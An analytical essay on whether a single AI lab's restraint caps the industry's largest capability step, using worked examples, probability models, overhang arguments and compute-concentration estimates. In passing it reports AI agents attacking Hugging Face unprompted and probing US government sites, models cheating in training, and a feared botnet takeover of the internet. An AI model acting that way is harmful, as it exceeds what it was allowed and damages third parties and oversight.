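# How the Concentration of Frontier Compute Determines Whether One AI Lab's Restraint Matters

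## What would it mean for one lab's small steps to limit everyone's?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. During 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for slower progress, arguing that safeguards were not keeping up with what the models could do. A company acting alone can improve its models in small steps, so that what it learns about keeping one model safe still applies to the next. This limits the jumps between that company's own models, but it is much less clear that it limits the largest jump in the industry, since other companies remain free to take bigger ones.

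### How developers build a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that predict what comes next in a piece of text. The University of Texas lecture slides *How models are made* divide building a model into two phases. In pretraining, a program runs an enormous amount of text through the model, compares each prediction with the word that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction a little better. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions or finish a task. Post-training shapes the model's behavior, mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as fixing a bug, a grader (often another program) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

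Post-training can make a model more capable as well as shape its behavior. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that large-scale reinforcement learning could bring out reasoning ability in a base model with very little other training. By that year some labs were using about as much computing power for post-training as for pretraining, according to *How Models Learn (It's Simpler Than You Think)*. The clearest case is OpenAI, which, according to the chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, so that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. A company can therefore stop pretraining and still have a much stronger model a year later.

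Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, converts it into money like this:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% for pretraining and only 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, where the chips spend much of their time generating attempts. It puts the peak speed of one Nvidia H800 chip at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. On 100,000 of these chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 39 days at 30% utilization and about 117 days at 10%. On 10,000 chips, the same run would take more than a year even at 30% utilization, and the rest of the field would have advanced by then.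 A company that doesn't own or rent a very large number of chips therefore has trouble competing.

Developers pay for all this because more compute has so far led to more capability in a fairly predictable way, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. NVIDIA's *What Is AI Training?* summarizes the early form of the pattern, in which performance improves predictably with the amount of data, the number of parameters and the compute used in pretraining. The pattern now extends to post-training and to the time a finished model spends working on an answer. NVIDIA sells the chips, but the basic finding does not depend on its account. Returns diminish steeply. Very roughly, each tenfold increase in compute yields an improvement of similar size, so the next improvement takes ten times as much compute as the last. Better methods and better data also increase the capability developers can get from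 a given amount of compute.

### Why the size of a step matters for safety

Most of what a developer knows about a model's safety comes from having worked with that model. Its staff test for dangerous abilities, tune the monitors that flag bad behavior, and change the training when the model cheats. None of this is guaranteed to work for a different model. If the next model is only slightly stronger, though, the old tests probably still cover most of what it can do, and any method that fails will probably fail mildly enough for someone to notice and fix it. A much stronger model may have abilities that no test was looking for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) bases its safety plan on this reasoning. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with compute, research effort and data, without large jumps.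 If so, developers can try out safety methods as they go, and current methods need not hold for arbitrarily capable systems. The evidence also has to come from a model reasonably close to the one that causes the worry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that addressing alignment risks with the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

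Small steps do not help much if they come too fast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains a simple way to write this down. Let the gap be the capability of AI minus the capability to control it, with both on one scale:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

If capability rises by 4 points a quarter and control by 3, the gap widens by a point every quarter, even without a sudden jump. The widening gap need not be large or dangerous, as the paper notes. Amodei feared this kind of gradual change in September, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI startup Hugging Face in July without being asked to. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with no worse aims might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. So a developer gains from small steps only if it also stays on each one long enough to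 learn something.

### Three kinds of restraint

Restraint here means that a developer trains or releases less capable models than it could. Limits on training are easy to confuse with limits on release. Amodei published a second essay on pacing on November 30, 2026, and the headlines about it differed. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) led with a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with a pause in the general release of new models.

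The simplest form of restraint is a smaller training run. The developer uses less compute than it has, or stops early, and builds a weaker model than it might have. This form is closest to the idea of small steps because the developer chooses how large the step is as well as when to take it.

A pause in training delays the next model. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that on September 25, 2026, OpenAI halted training of its latest models for the second time in three months and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Users would hardly have noticed. The pause applied only to internal development, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid interface for programmers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business daily 北京商报.

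How much a pause delays depends on what stops. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage quoted in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Research at the company continued, and OpenAI's 18 months on one base model show how much a lab can do without new pretraining. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) ran the delay through a forecasting model and found a median setback to dangerous capabilities of two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. That estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulation, and Lifland's group wants a much longer pause than any currently proposed. Still, it is hard to dispute that six weeks without pretraining set progress back by much less than six weeks.

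Delayed or limited release is a different matter, since the model already exists. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported. The public could not use the model. The frontier, in the sense of the highest capability that any developer's model has reached, did not move down by a single point, because an unreleased model counts toward it as much as a released one. (It follows that outsiders never know quite where the frontier is.)

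A company can use an unreleased model to help build its successor, so delaying release need not slow the next round of training. As its other measure, Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up through the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. By his numbers, the two-week wait delays automation more than the six-week delay in release does, because it slows the research itself.

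### Own steps and frontier steps

Whether a step is small depends on which earlier model it is measured from. A developer's own step is the gain from one of its models to its next. A frontier step is the gain over the best model that any developer had built before. Suppose there are two labs, and capability is scored on an invented scale. Lab A's best model scores 100 and Lab B's scores 80. Lab A then trains a model that scores 104. The table shows that step and three things Lab B might do next.

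| New model | Score | Same lab's previous best | Best anywhere before | Own step | Frontier step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's next model | 104 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Lab B, modest run | 95 | 80 | 104 | 15 | 0 |
| Lab B, large run | 106 | 80 | 104 | 26 | 2 |
| Lab B, very large run | 120 | 80 | 104 | 40 | 16 |

Lab B's large run produces a model 26 points better than its own previous best but only 2 points better than the world's previous best. A follower can therefore take a very large step relative to its own models while moving the frontier only a little.

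The frontier step measures how far a model goes beyond anyone's experience, and the own step measures how far it goes beyond its builders' experience. A small frontier step is therefore reassuring about the world as a whole, but less so about the lab that takes it. When Lab B reaches 106, Lab A has already tested a model at 104. Lab B benefits from that work only if Lab A has published its findings or the knowledge has spread some other way, and if the methods carry over to a model that Lab B built differently.

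Now suppose Lab A promises that none of its own steps will exceed 4 points. A lab's previous best can never be higher than the best anywhere, so a frontier step can never be larger than the own step that produced it, and the promise caps Lab A's frontier steps at 4 as well. If every lab made the same promise, no frontier step in the industry could exceed 4. With Lab A alone, the largest step in the industry over some period is

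$$S = \max(f_A, f_B, f_C, \dots), \qquad f_A \le 4$$

where each $f$ is the largest frontier step that one lab takes in that period. Lab A controls one entry in the list. If Lab B makes its very large run, S is 16, whatever Lab A has promised. The promise holds S at 4 only if something else keeps every other entry at or below 4. The others may lack the compute or the knowledge to go further, or they may be able to go further and choose not to, possibly because Lab A held back.

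In reality, several labs are near the top. In the passage about the six-week delay, Amodei says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

On one view, a lab that pauses alone only changes who leads, because its rivals keep going and reach the same point. Anthropic itself warned of this in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). On the opposite view, a pause by the leading lab slows the others, because they have less to learn from and copy, or persuades them to hold back too.

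Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for persuasion through a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a careful practice is possible, recruits and customers come to prefer it, and competitors adopt it. In a small example from September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied in a post that his company would do the same (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Altman also agreed with the general idea of pacing, but he promised to match only the evaluator access, which is a much smaller sacrifice than a smaller training run. Amodei concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees that concession as the central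 problem, because a company that races to set an example gives its rivals a reason to race as well.

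## When does a single lab's restraint cap the largest step?

Lab A's promise binds one lab, while the largest step in the industry is a maximum over all of them. The promise therefore caps the industry only if every other lab stays below a certain height. Let F be the best capability any model has reached so far, let s be the largest step Lab A allows itself, and let $R_i$ be the best model that rival i could finish next. Frontier steps are sure to stay within s only while

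$$\max_i R_i \le F + s$$

A rival that could go past F + s, because it has the chips and the know-how, may decide not to. The cap then holds because of that rival's decision, which Lab A doesn't control. The arithmetic below assumes that rivals build the same systems on the same schedule whatever Lab A does. Real rivals react to each other, so the arithmetic gives only part of the answer.

Anthropic has already rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, around this condition. The policy used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable no matter what other developers did. The current version drops that promise on the grounds that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Some commitments now apply only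 when Anthropic can be confident that competitors are doing the same. A company that would rather keep building has an obvious interest in this argument. The argument also omits that a developer with weak protections sets the pace only if it can get past F + s, which a developer two years behind cannot do.

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative. Lab A starts at 160 and chooses to train models that gain only 2 points every four months, so s = 2. Its only rival gains 5 points every four months and releases each model just before Lab A does. Both labs release a model as soon as they finish training it. The table shows the example with a near rival that starts at 157 and with a distant rival that starts at 150.

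| Month | Lab A | Near rival | Near rival's frontier step | Distant rival | Distant rival's frontier step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 157 | – | 150 | – |
| 4 | 162 | 162 | 2 | 155 | 0 |
| 8 | 164 | 167 | **5** | 160 | 0 |
| 12 | 166 | 172 | 5 | 165 | 1 |
| 16 | 168 | 177 | 5 | 170 | **4** |
| 20 | 170 | 182 | 5 | 175 | 5 |

In the case with a near rival, the rival's month 4 model beats the old best of 160 by exactly 2 points, which is within the cap. Lab A then matches it at 162. In month 8 the rival releases a model at 167, which raises the frontier by 5 points at once. In the case with a distant rival, the rival doesn't pass Lab A until month 12, and then by only one point. Lab A retakes the lead with 166, and in month 16 the rival reaches 170, 4 points above the previous best.

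A short formula gives these dates. Let d be the rival's starting distance behind Lab A and r its gain per release. Just before the rival's nth release, Lab A has made n − 1 small steps, so the rival's frontier step, if it makes one, is

$$\text{step}_n = n(r - s) + s - d$$

This is larger than s as soon as n is larger than d/(r − s). For the near rival that ratio is 3/3 = 1, so the second release breaks the cap. For the distant rival it is 10/3, or about 3.3, so the fourth release does. (The formula holds up to the first release that breaks the cap. After that the rival is in front, and each of its frontier steps is simply r.)

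A rival breaks a stricter cap sooner, because the timing depends on the difference between the rival's speed and Lab A's. If Lab A allowed itself 4 points per release instead of 2, the near rival would not break the cap until month 16, and the distant rival would not break it until month 44. Stopping is worse on this measure than going slowly. If Lab A stopped at 160, the distant rival would first exceed the 2-point cap in month 12, with a step of 5 points. In the table, this happens four months later and with a step of 4 points, because Lab A's small releases keep raising the level the rival has to exceed.

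The restraint does lower the frontier. If Lab A had also gained 5 points per release, the best model in month 16 would have scored 180. With restraint, it scores 177 when the rival is near and 170 when the rival is distant. Once the rival has taken over, the frontier is lower by exactly the lead Lab A gave up. At 5 points every four months, the 3-point lead equals about two and a half months of progress and the 10-point lead equals eight.

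The speeds in the example, 15 points a year for the rival and 6 for Lab A, are close to real ones. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The frontier on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability had improved by 6 points a year.

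The scale's zero point is arbitrary, but a 10-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on it. When the index was new, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's "time horizon". This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, that the model completes in half of its attempts. At that rate, Lab A's cap lets the time horizon grow by about a third with each release, and the near rival's step in month 8 doubles it.

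The same formula applies to actual scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, scored 174. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If Anthropic had then limited itself to 2 points every four months while OpenAI went on gaining 5, OpenAI would have exceeded the 2-point cap after eight months, with a 3-point step.

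A more elaborate simulation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) gives an answer of the same order. A leader that pauses alone can do so for at most 12 months before the follower overtakes it. That figure depends partly on the simulation's calibration, in which the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. If both sides pause for two years, the time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months to under six. A lead measured in months can therefore shrink even when neither lab trains a better model, because the computing power available to the follower keeps growing.

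### Adding rivals

With several rivals, the cap breaks when the first of them breaks it. Nobody knows rivals' plans well enough to draw up a release table for each, so it is easier to give each one a chance. If each of N rivals independently has probability p of exceeding the cap in a given period, the cap survives the period with probability

$$P(\text{cap holds}) = (1 - p)^N$$

If each rival independently has a 30% chance of breaking Lab A's cap in a given period, the chance that the cap holds for that period is 70% with one rival, 24% with four and 3% with ten. One rival over four periods is as likely to break the cap as four rivals over one period. For Lab A to be 90% sure that its cap will hold for one period, a lone rival's chance of breaking it can be at most 10%, but if there are ten rivals, each one's chance can be only about 1%.

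Rivals differ in how likely they are to exceed the cap, so the general formula multiplies together each one's chance of staying within it. If three rivals each have a 30% chance of exceeding the cap, it holds 34% of the time. Adding seven weak rivals at 1% each lowers that only to 32%, compared with 3% if all ten were strong. The number of rivals with a serious chance of getting past F + s in the period is therefore much more useful to Lab A than the total number of AI companies.

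Independence is the weakest assumption here. Labs buy many of the same chips, read the same papers and hire from each other, so their good and bad periods tend to coincide. Suppose that in half of all periods a new method spreads and gives every rival a 50% chance of exceeding the cap, while in the other half each has only a 10% chance. Each rival's average chance is still 30%, but the cap now holds in 36% of periods with four rivals, up from 24% under independence, and in 17% with ten, up from 3%. Breaches cluster in the same periods, leaving more periods with none. In the extreme case where all rivals succeed or fail together, they count as one rival and the cap holds 70% of the time, however many there are.

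Reasoning models were a shock of this kind. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's o1-mini was 6.6 points above the previous best model in September 2024, and o1 added another 6 in December. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 6.6 points more than the model DeepSeek had released less than four weeks earlier. By the end of February, Google and Anthropic had also released reasoning models. A count of quiet periods before September 2024 would have made a small cap look quite safe, but all four labs changed method within the next half year. Positive correlation raises the chance that a cap holds in any one period, but it also makes a run of quiet periods weaker evidence about the next one.

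Relying on the same chip supply can raise or lower the chance that every rival stays under the cap. A disruption at a common supplier holds all the rivals back at once, so they behave like fewer rivals. But when labs bid against each other for a fixed supply, the chips one lab fails to get go to another. Suppose three rivals each have a 30% chance of getting enough chips to exceed the cap, and only one of them can get that many. The chance that none does is 10%, against 34% if their chances were independent. I can't offer a general rule for which effect is larger, because that depends on whether the supply is short for everyone or merely unevenly divided.

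### When the restrained lab is behind

This assumes that the lab holding back is in the lead. A follower's frontier steps are usually zero, so capping them at 2 points usually has no effect. If the distant rival had made Lab A's promise while Lab A went ahead at full speed, the frontier would still have moved 5 points every four months.

While another lab leads, a follower's restraint helps cap the largest step only if the leader is also holding back. It then removes one rival that might break the leader's cap. If four rivals each have a 30% chance of breaking the cap in a given period, removing one raises the cap's chance of surviving that period from 24% to 34%. A follower's promise can also start to matter later, if the follower would otherwise have taken the lead.

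### Pausing and then resuming

A lab that pauses may take a larger step afterwards. During the pause, its chip supply may keep growing and its researchers may keep having ideas, and its first model after the pause can use both. This unused capability is usually called an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple cases. In one, the lab catches up with the curve it would have followed without the pause. In the other, it resumes at its old rate, so a six-month pause leaves it permanently six months behind. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall somewhere between the two but does not know where.

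How much this matters for the frontier depends on what rivals did during the pause. Suppose Lab A normally gains 5 points every four months, like its rival, but skips its releases in months 4 and 8. Without the pause, it would have reached 175 in month 12. The table shows the frontier step Lab A takes when it returns in month 12, with the rivals from the earlier example.

| Catch-up after the pause | Lab A's new score | Own step | Frontier step, near rival | Frontier step, distant rival | Frontier step, no rival |
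|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Half | 170 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Full | 175 | 15 | 3 | 10 | 15 |

The near rival has reached 172 by then, so even a full recovery moves the frontier by only 3 points. With no rival, all 15 points are new to the world. The overhang problem is therefore worst when rivals are far behind or absent, which is also when a single lab's restraint has the most leverage. A pause that every lab joins has the same problem, because no one advances the frontier in the meantime. Lab A's own step is the same size in each case, and its staff are equally far from the last model they know well.

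New chips alone probably don't make the step after a short pause much larger. The rate at which new AI computing capacity arrives grows about 2.5-fold each year, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A lab whose total capacity grew at that rate would have about 1.6 times as much after six months. If each tenfold increase in compute brings a similar gain, this increase would bring about a fifth of that gain. A pause of several years would allow a much larger gain.

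Ideas are harder to quantify. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats better methods as the product of experiments, so progress in methods depends on the compute available for experiments. If this is right, a lab that stops only its big training runs still accumulates ideas, but far fewer if it also stops its experiments. A lab that pauses only releases accumulates the most, in a sense, because it has already built the stronger model and keeps learning from it.

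There are also reasons to doubt that a paused lab would fully recover. As AI Impacts points out, a very large training run goes better if the lab has recently done one a tenth of the size. A paused lab also forgoes some of the revenue, researchers, research help, and data for the next model that stronger models bring. AI Impacts also doubts that labs make up for smaller runs by finding better methods faster, because the people who scale up training runs can't easily switch to inventing methods. None of this evidence comes from a lab that actually paused at the frontier and was then free to resume, and good historical comparisons are scarce.

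Nor is it settled that faster progress after a pause makes things worse. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, from October 2026, a lab with growing compute crosses later levels of capability faster once it resumes. The change in total risk is

$$\Delta H = \text{exposure while waiting} - \text{exposure saved after resuming}$$

The calculation assumes that the lab learns nothing during the pause. It also assumes that danger builds up with the time spent at each level, so moving faster through the later levels after a pause reduces the danger. This reduction exactly offsets the danger added by the pause if the pause begins in month 12.8 of the model's timeline, and a later pause raises total risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that the conclusion changes if danger grows more than proportionally with speed, because the faster recovery can then add risk. The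 case for small steps relies on a very similar assumption, since a lab that rushes through several levels has less chance to learn at any of them.

An overhang also makes a large jump possible but not inevitable, because Lab A can come back from a pause and spread its stored-up progress over many 2-point releases. But it would then have to wait even longer to build a model already within its reach, with rivals nearby, and the commercial pressure to take the whole step at once would be considerable.

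### Why more labs can also mean smaller steps

More rivals have so far meant more ways to break the cap. But they also help by filling the gaps between each other's models, so a lab that takes a large step beyond its own previous model moves the frontier less.

Google took a step of this kind in November 2025. By Epoch AI's scores, Gemini 3 Pro beat Google's previous best model by 7.2 points and the frontier, the best existing model from any lab, by 2.8. OpenAI held the frontier at the time. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat the company's previous best by 4.8 points and the frontier by 0.8. From o1 to Fable 5, no model raised the frontier by more than 3.2 points.

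Removing OpenAI's models from that record gives a rough idea of how much the interleaving matters. The largest frontier step among the remaining labs over the same period would have been 6.1 points, for Gemini 3 Pro. With only OpenAI's models, it would have been 4.8. This comparison leaves the remaining models unchanged, although the other labs would surely have built different ones without OpenAI to chase. The longer history is consistent with interleaving making steps smaller. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, the top spot has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it in February 2024, and the jumps have become smaller as the changes came faster.

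Concentration has two opposing effects. Having fewer capable labs means fewer chances that one leaps far ahead, but also a wider gap after each ordinary step. Both effects appear in the worked example. If neither lab had held back, the near rival would have reached 162 in month 4 and Lab A 165 right after, followed by 167 and 170 in month 8. The frontier would have kept moving in steps of 2 and 3 points indefinitely. Lab A's restraint keeps every step within 2 points until month 8, but each step after that is 5 points because Lab A no longer releases a model between the near rival's models. Judged only by the largest frontier step, Lab A's restraint made things worse. It helped against the distant rival, because every step would have been 5 points from the start without restraint, whereas no step exceeded 2 points until month 16 with it.

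That result against the near rival should be discounted, because labs that release within days of each other trained their models at the same time, and neither learned from the other's model before finishing its own. A step of 2 followed immediately by a step of 3 gives the world about as much time to adjust as a single step of 5. Interleaving helps only if the releases are far enough apart for someone to study each model and share the findings. The labs must also be at different levels. If two labs both go from 160 to 165 a month apart, the first release still moves the frontier by 5 points and the second doesn't move it.

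Interleaving also does little to limit a very large leap. If a rival's model is 3 points above a lab's last one, a 5-point improvement over the lab's own last model advances the frontier by only 2 points, but a 30-point improvement still advances it by 27. In practice, larger steps can still occur when several labs are close to the frontier. In late October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, just below OpenAI and Anthropic, which shared first place. Less than three weeks later, Fable 5.2 advanced the frontier by 5 points, more than any release between o1 and Fable 5.

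Concentration mostly helps a leader that is holding back. The leader's own cap keeps its steps small, so it doesn't need other labs to fill the gaps, and there are fewer rivals to threaten the cap. The wider gaps that come with concentration are a problem if no lab is restrained, or once an unrestrained rival has taken the lead. If there is only one lab, its promise alone determines the size of every frontier step, for as long as the lab keeps it.

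### What has to be measured

Applying any of this requires knowing how many rivals have a real chance of passing F + s, how far behind they are, how fast they move, and how they respond when the leader slows. The number of rivals depends largely on who has enough computing power. The other three all have complications.

A restrained leader needs to know the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Most published gaps are backward-looking and measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) calculates both. In July, the backward-looking gap between the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the American frontier was about five months. But Moonshot seemed likely to need almost nine months to match Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April.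 Similarly, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months in 2026. At the speeds in the worked example, a rival 8 points behind would take 12 months to break Lab A's cap.

The scores are too imprecise to verify a 2-point cap. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Scores also change as new test results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, and by November its score was 169, a shift larger than Lab A's whole cap. An outsider could check a trend over several releases, but not whether a particular model stayed within the cap. The index also doesn't include unreleased models.

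Estimates of how fast each lab improves rest on few models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that OpenAI and Moonshot each gain about 14 points a year, the Chinese developer Z.ai 16, and Anthropic 25. But Anthropic's figure falls to 18 without Mythos Preview, whose score was converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. A rival that started at the near rival's position and gained 25 points a year would break Lab A's cap with its first release.

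The rival's response matters most, and it is the one thing the worked example holds fixed. Suppose Lab A's restraint leads its rival to slow down as well, from 5 points per release to 3. The near rival then breaks the cap in month 16 instead of month 8, and the distant rival in month 44 instead of month 16. At 2 points per release, neither ever breaks it. If the rival instead sees an opening and speeds up to 7 points, the near rival breaks the cap in month 4 and the distant rival in month 12. By comparison, an error of 3 points in the distant rival's starting score would move its date by only four months either way.

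## How many developers have frontier-scale compute?

According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the five developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI lab, called xAI until SpaceX bought it). Developers rarely publish how many chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from electricity use, spending, financial filings and data centers.

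The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates in millions of H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The 2025 figures come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and the 2024 figures from *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Developer | December 2024 | December 2025 | 90% range, December 2025 | Share of the five, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
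| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

Epoch AI compares different chips by the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100s. These are theoretical peaks, and actual speed depends on the task.

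### How firm the estimates are

OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales figures to work out which chips OpenAI had probably added each year, then calculated how many of them that much power could run. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill for the year, $16.3 billion, gives nearly the same number, 1.64 million.

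The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI's estimate starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI has some reason to understate a rival's capacity. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere, so a total above a million is plausible. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, while its power capacity, according to the memo, was about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and a late surge in capacity could explain the difference, but Epoch AI has not resolved it.

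Google and Meta spread their chips over many uses, so the estimates for their labs involve more guesswork. For Google DeepMind the calculation is

$$4.98 \text{ million owned} \times 0.69 \text{ running} \times 0.46 \text{ for DeepMind} \approx 1.58 \text{ million}$$

The last factor could be between about a third and two-thirds. Meta's lab gets roughly half of Meta's working chips, and Meta uses most of the others to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. The range is narrowest for SpaceXAI because SpaceX, now a public company, has described its two large sites near Memphis in its filings.

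The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. OpenAI was almost certainly ahead of Anthropic, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

These numbers go out of date quickly. Epoch AI has no comparable set for 2026, but its documentation puts SpaceXAI at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by the middle of the year. Anthropic gained about 280,000 by renting SpaceX's older Memphis site and about 200,000 at the Indiana campus, which would bring it to nearly 1.7 million, not counting any other additions. OpenAI's spending plans suggest that its fleet will more than triple over the year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than OpenAI's whole fleet nine months earlier.

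### Owning chips and using them

The list of companies that own AI chips is quite different. By Epoch AI's count, five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), or roughly three times what its own lab used. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost no compute and rented it from cloud companies. A count of owners would therefore include Oracle, which mainly rents its chips out, and miss two of the leading developers.

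The five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. Installation takes time, so only about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. The medians in the table add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the higher figure and 51% of the lower one. (The longer delay would also shrink the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta, which brings the second share back under half.)

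The remaining compute probably serves smaller developers, users of open-weight models, recommendation systems, and work on images, biology and robotics. A leading lab that holds back has to consider this compute too, because its owners can reassign it. Google could double DeepMind's share without buying more chips, but it would have to take the capacity from its cloud customers or other products. Amazon and Microsoft also own very large amounts of compute and have their own labs, which Epoch AI considers much less advanced than Google's and Meta's.

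### How much of a lab's compute goes into training

At any given time, most of a lab's chips are not training its next flagship model. Many run finished models for customers, which is called inference. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, leaving roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. Anthropic's split leaned further toward research, with $4.1 billion spent on training compute that year and about $2.7 billion on inference, by Epoch AI's breakdown. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third of it went to serving customers.

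Even within research and development, final training runs use less compute than experiments do. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. A lab tests new methods on small models before it risks months of work on a large one, and many of those tests fail. The final run can also be small relative to a lab's total compute. In late 2024, Meta owned more than 700,000 H100-equivalents and built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s.

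The formula for training time implies that OpenAI's 900,000 research chips, at 30% utilization, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over four days and a run ten times larger in about 43 days. In practice, a lab would use only part of the fleet for the run and wait longer, so that experiments could continue.

A lab that holds back only on final training runs can therefore still use most of its research compute for experiments. A rival that wants to overtake it can move chips from experiments or from serving customers to a large training run, at least for a few months.

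### From five labs to an effective number

A plain count treats SpaceXAI and OpenAI as equals, though OpenAI had almost three times as much compute. The effective number of developers corrects for this. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, and economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is. For the five medians it gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{0.284^2 + 0.258^2 + 0.194^2 + 0.163^2 + 0.100^2} \approx 4.5$$

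These labs' compute is therefore about as concentrated as if it were split equally among 4.5 labs. If one lab had 90% of the compute and the other four shared the rest equally, the equivalent number of labs would be 1.2.

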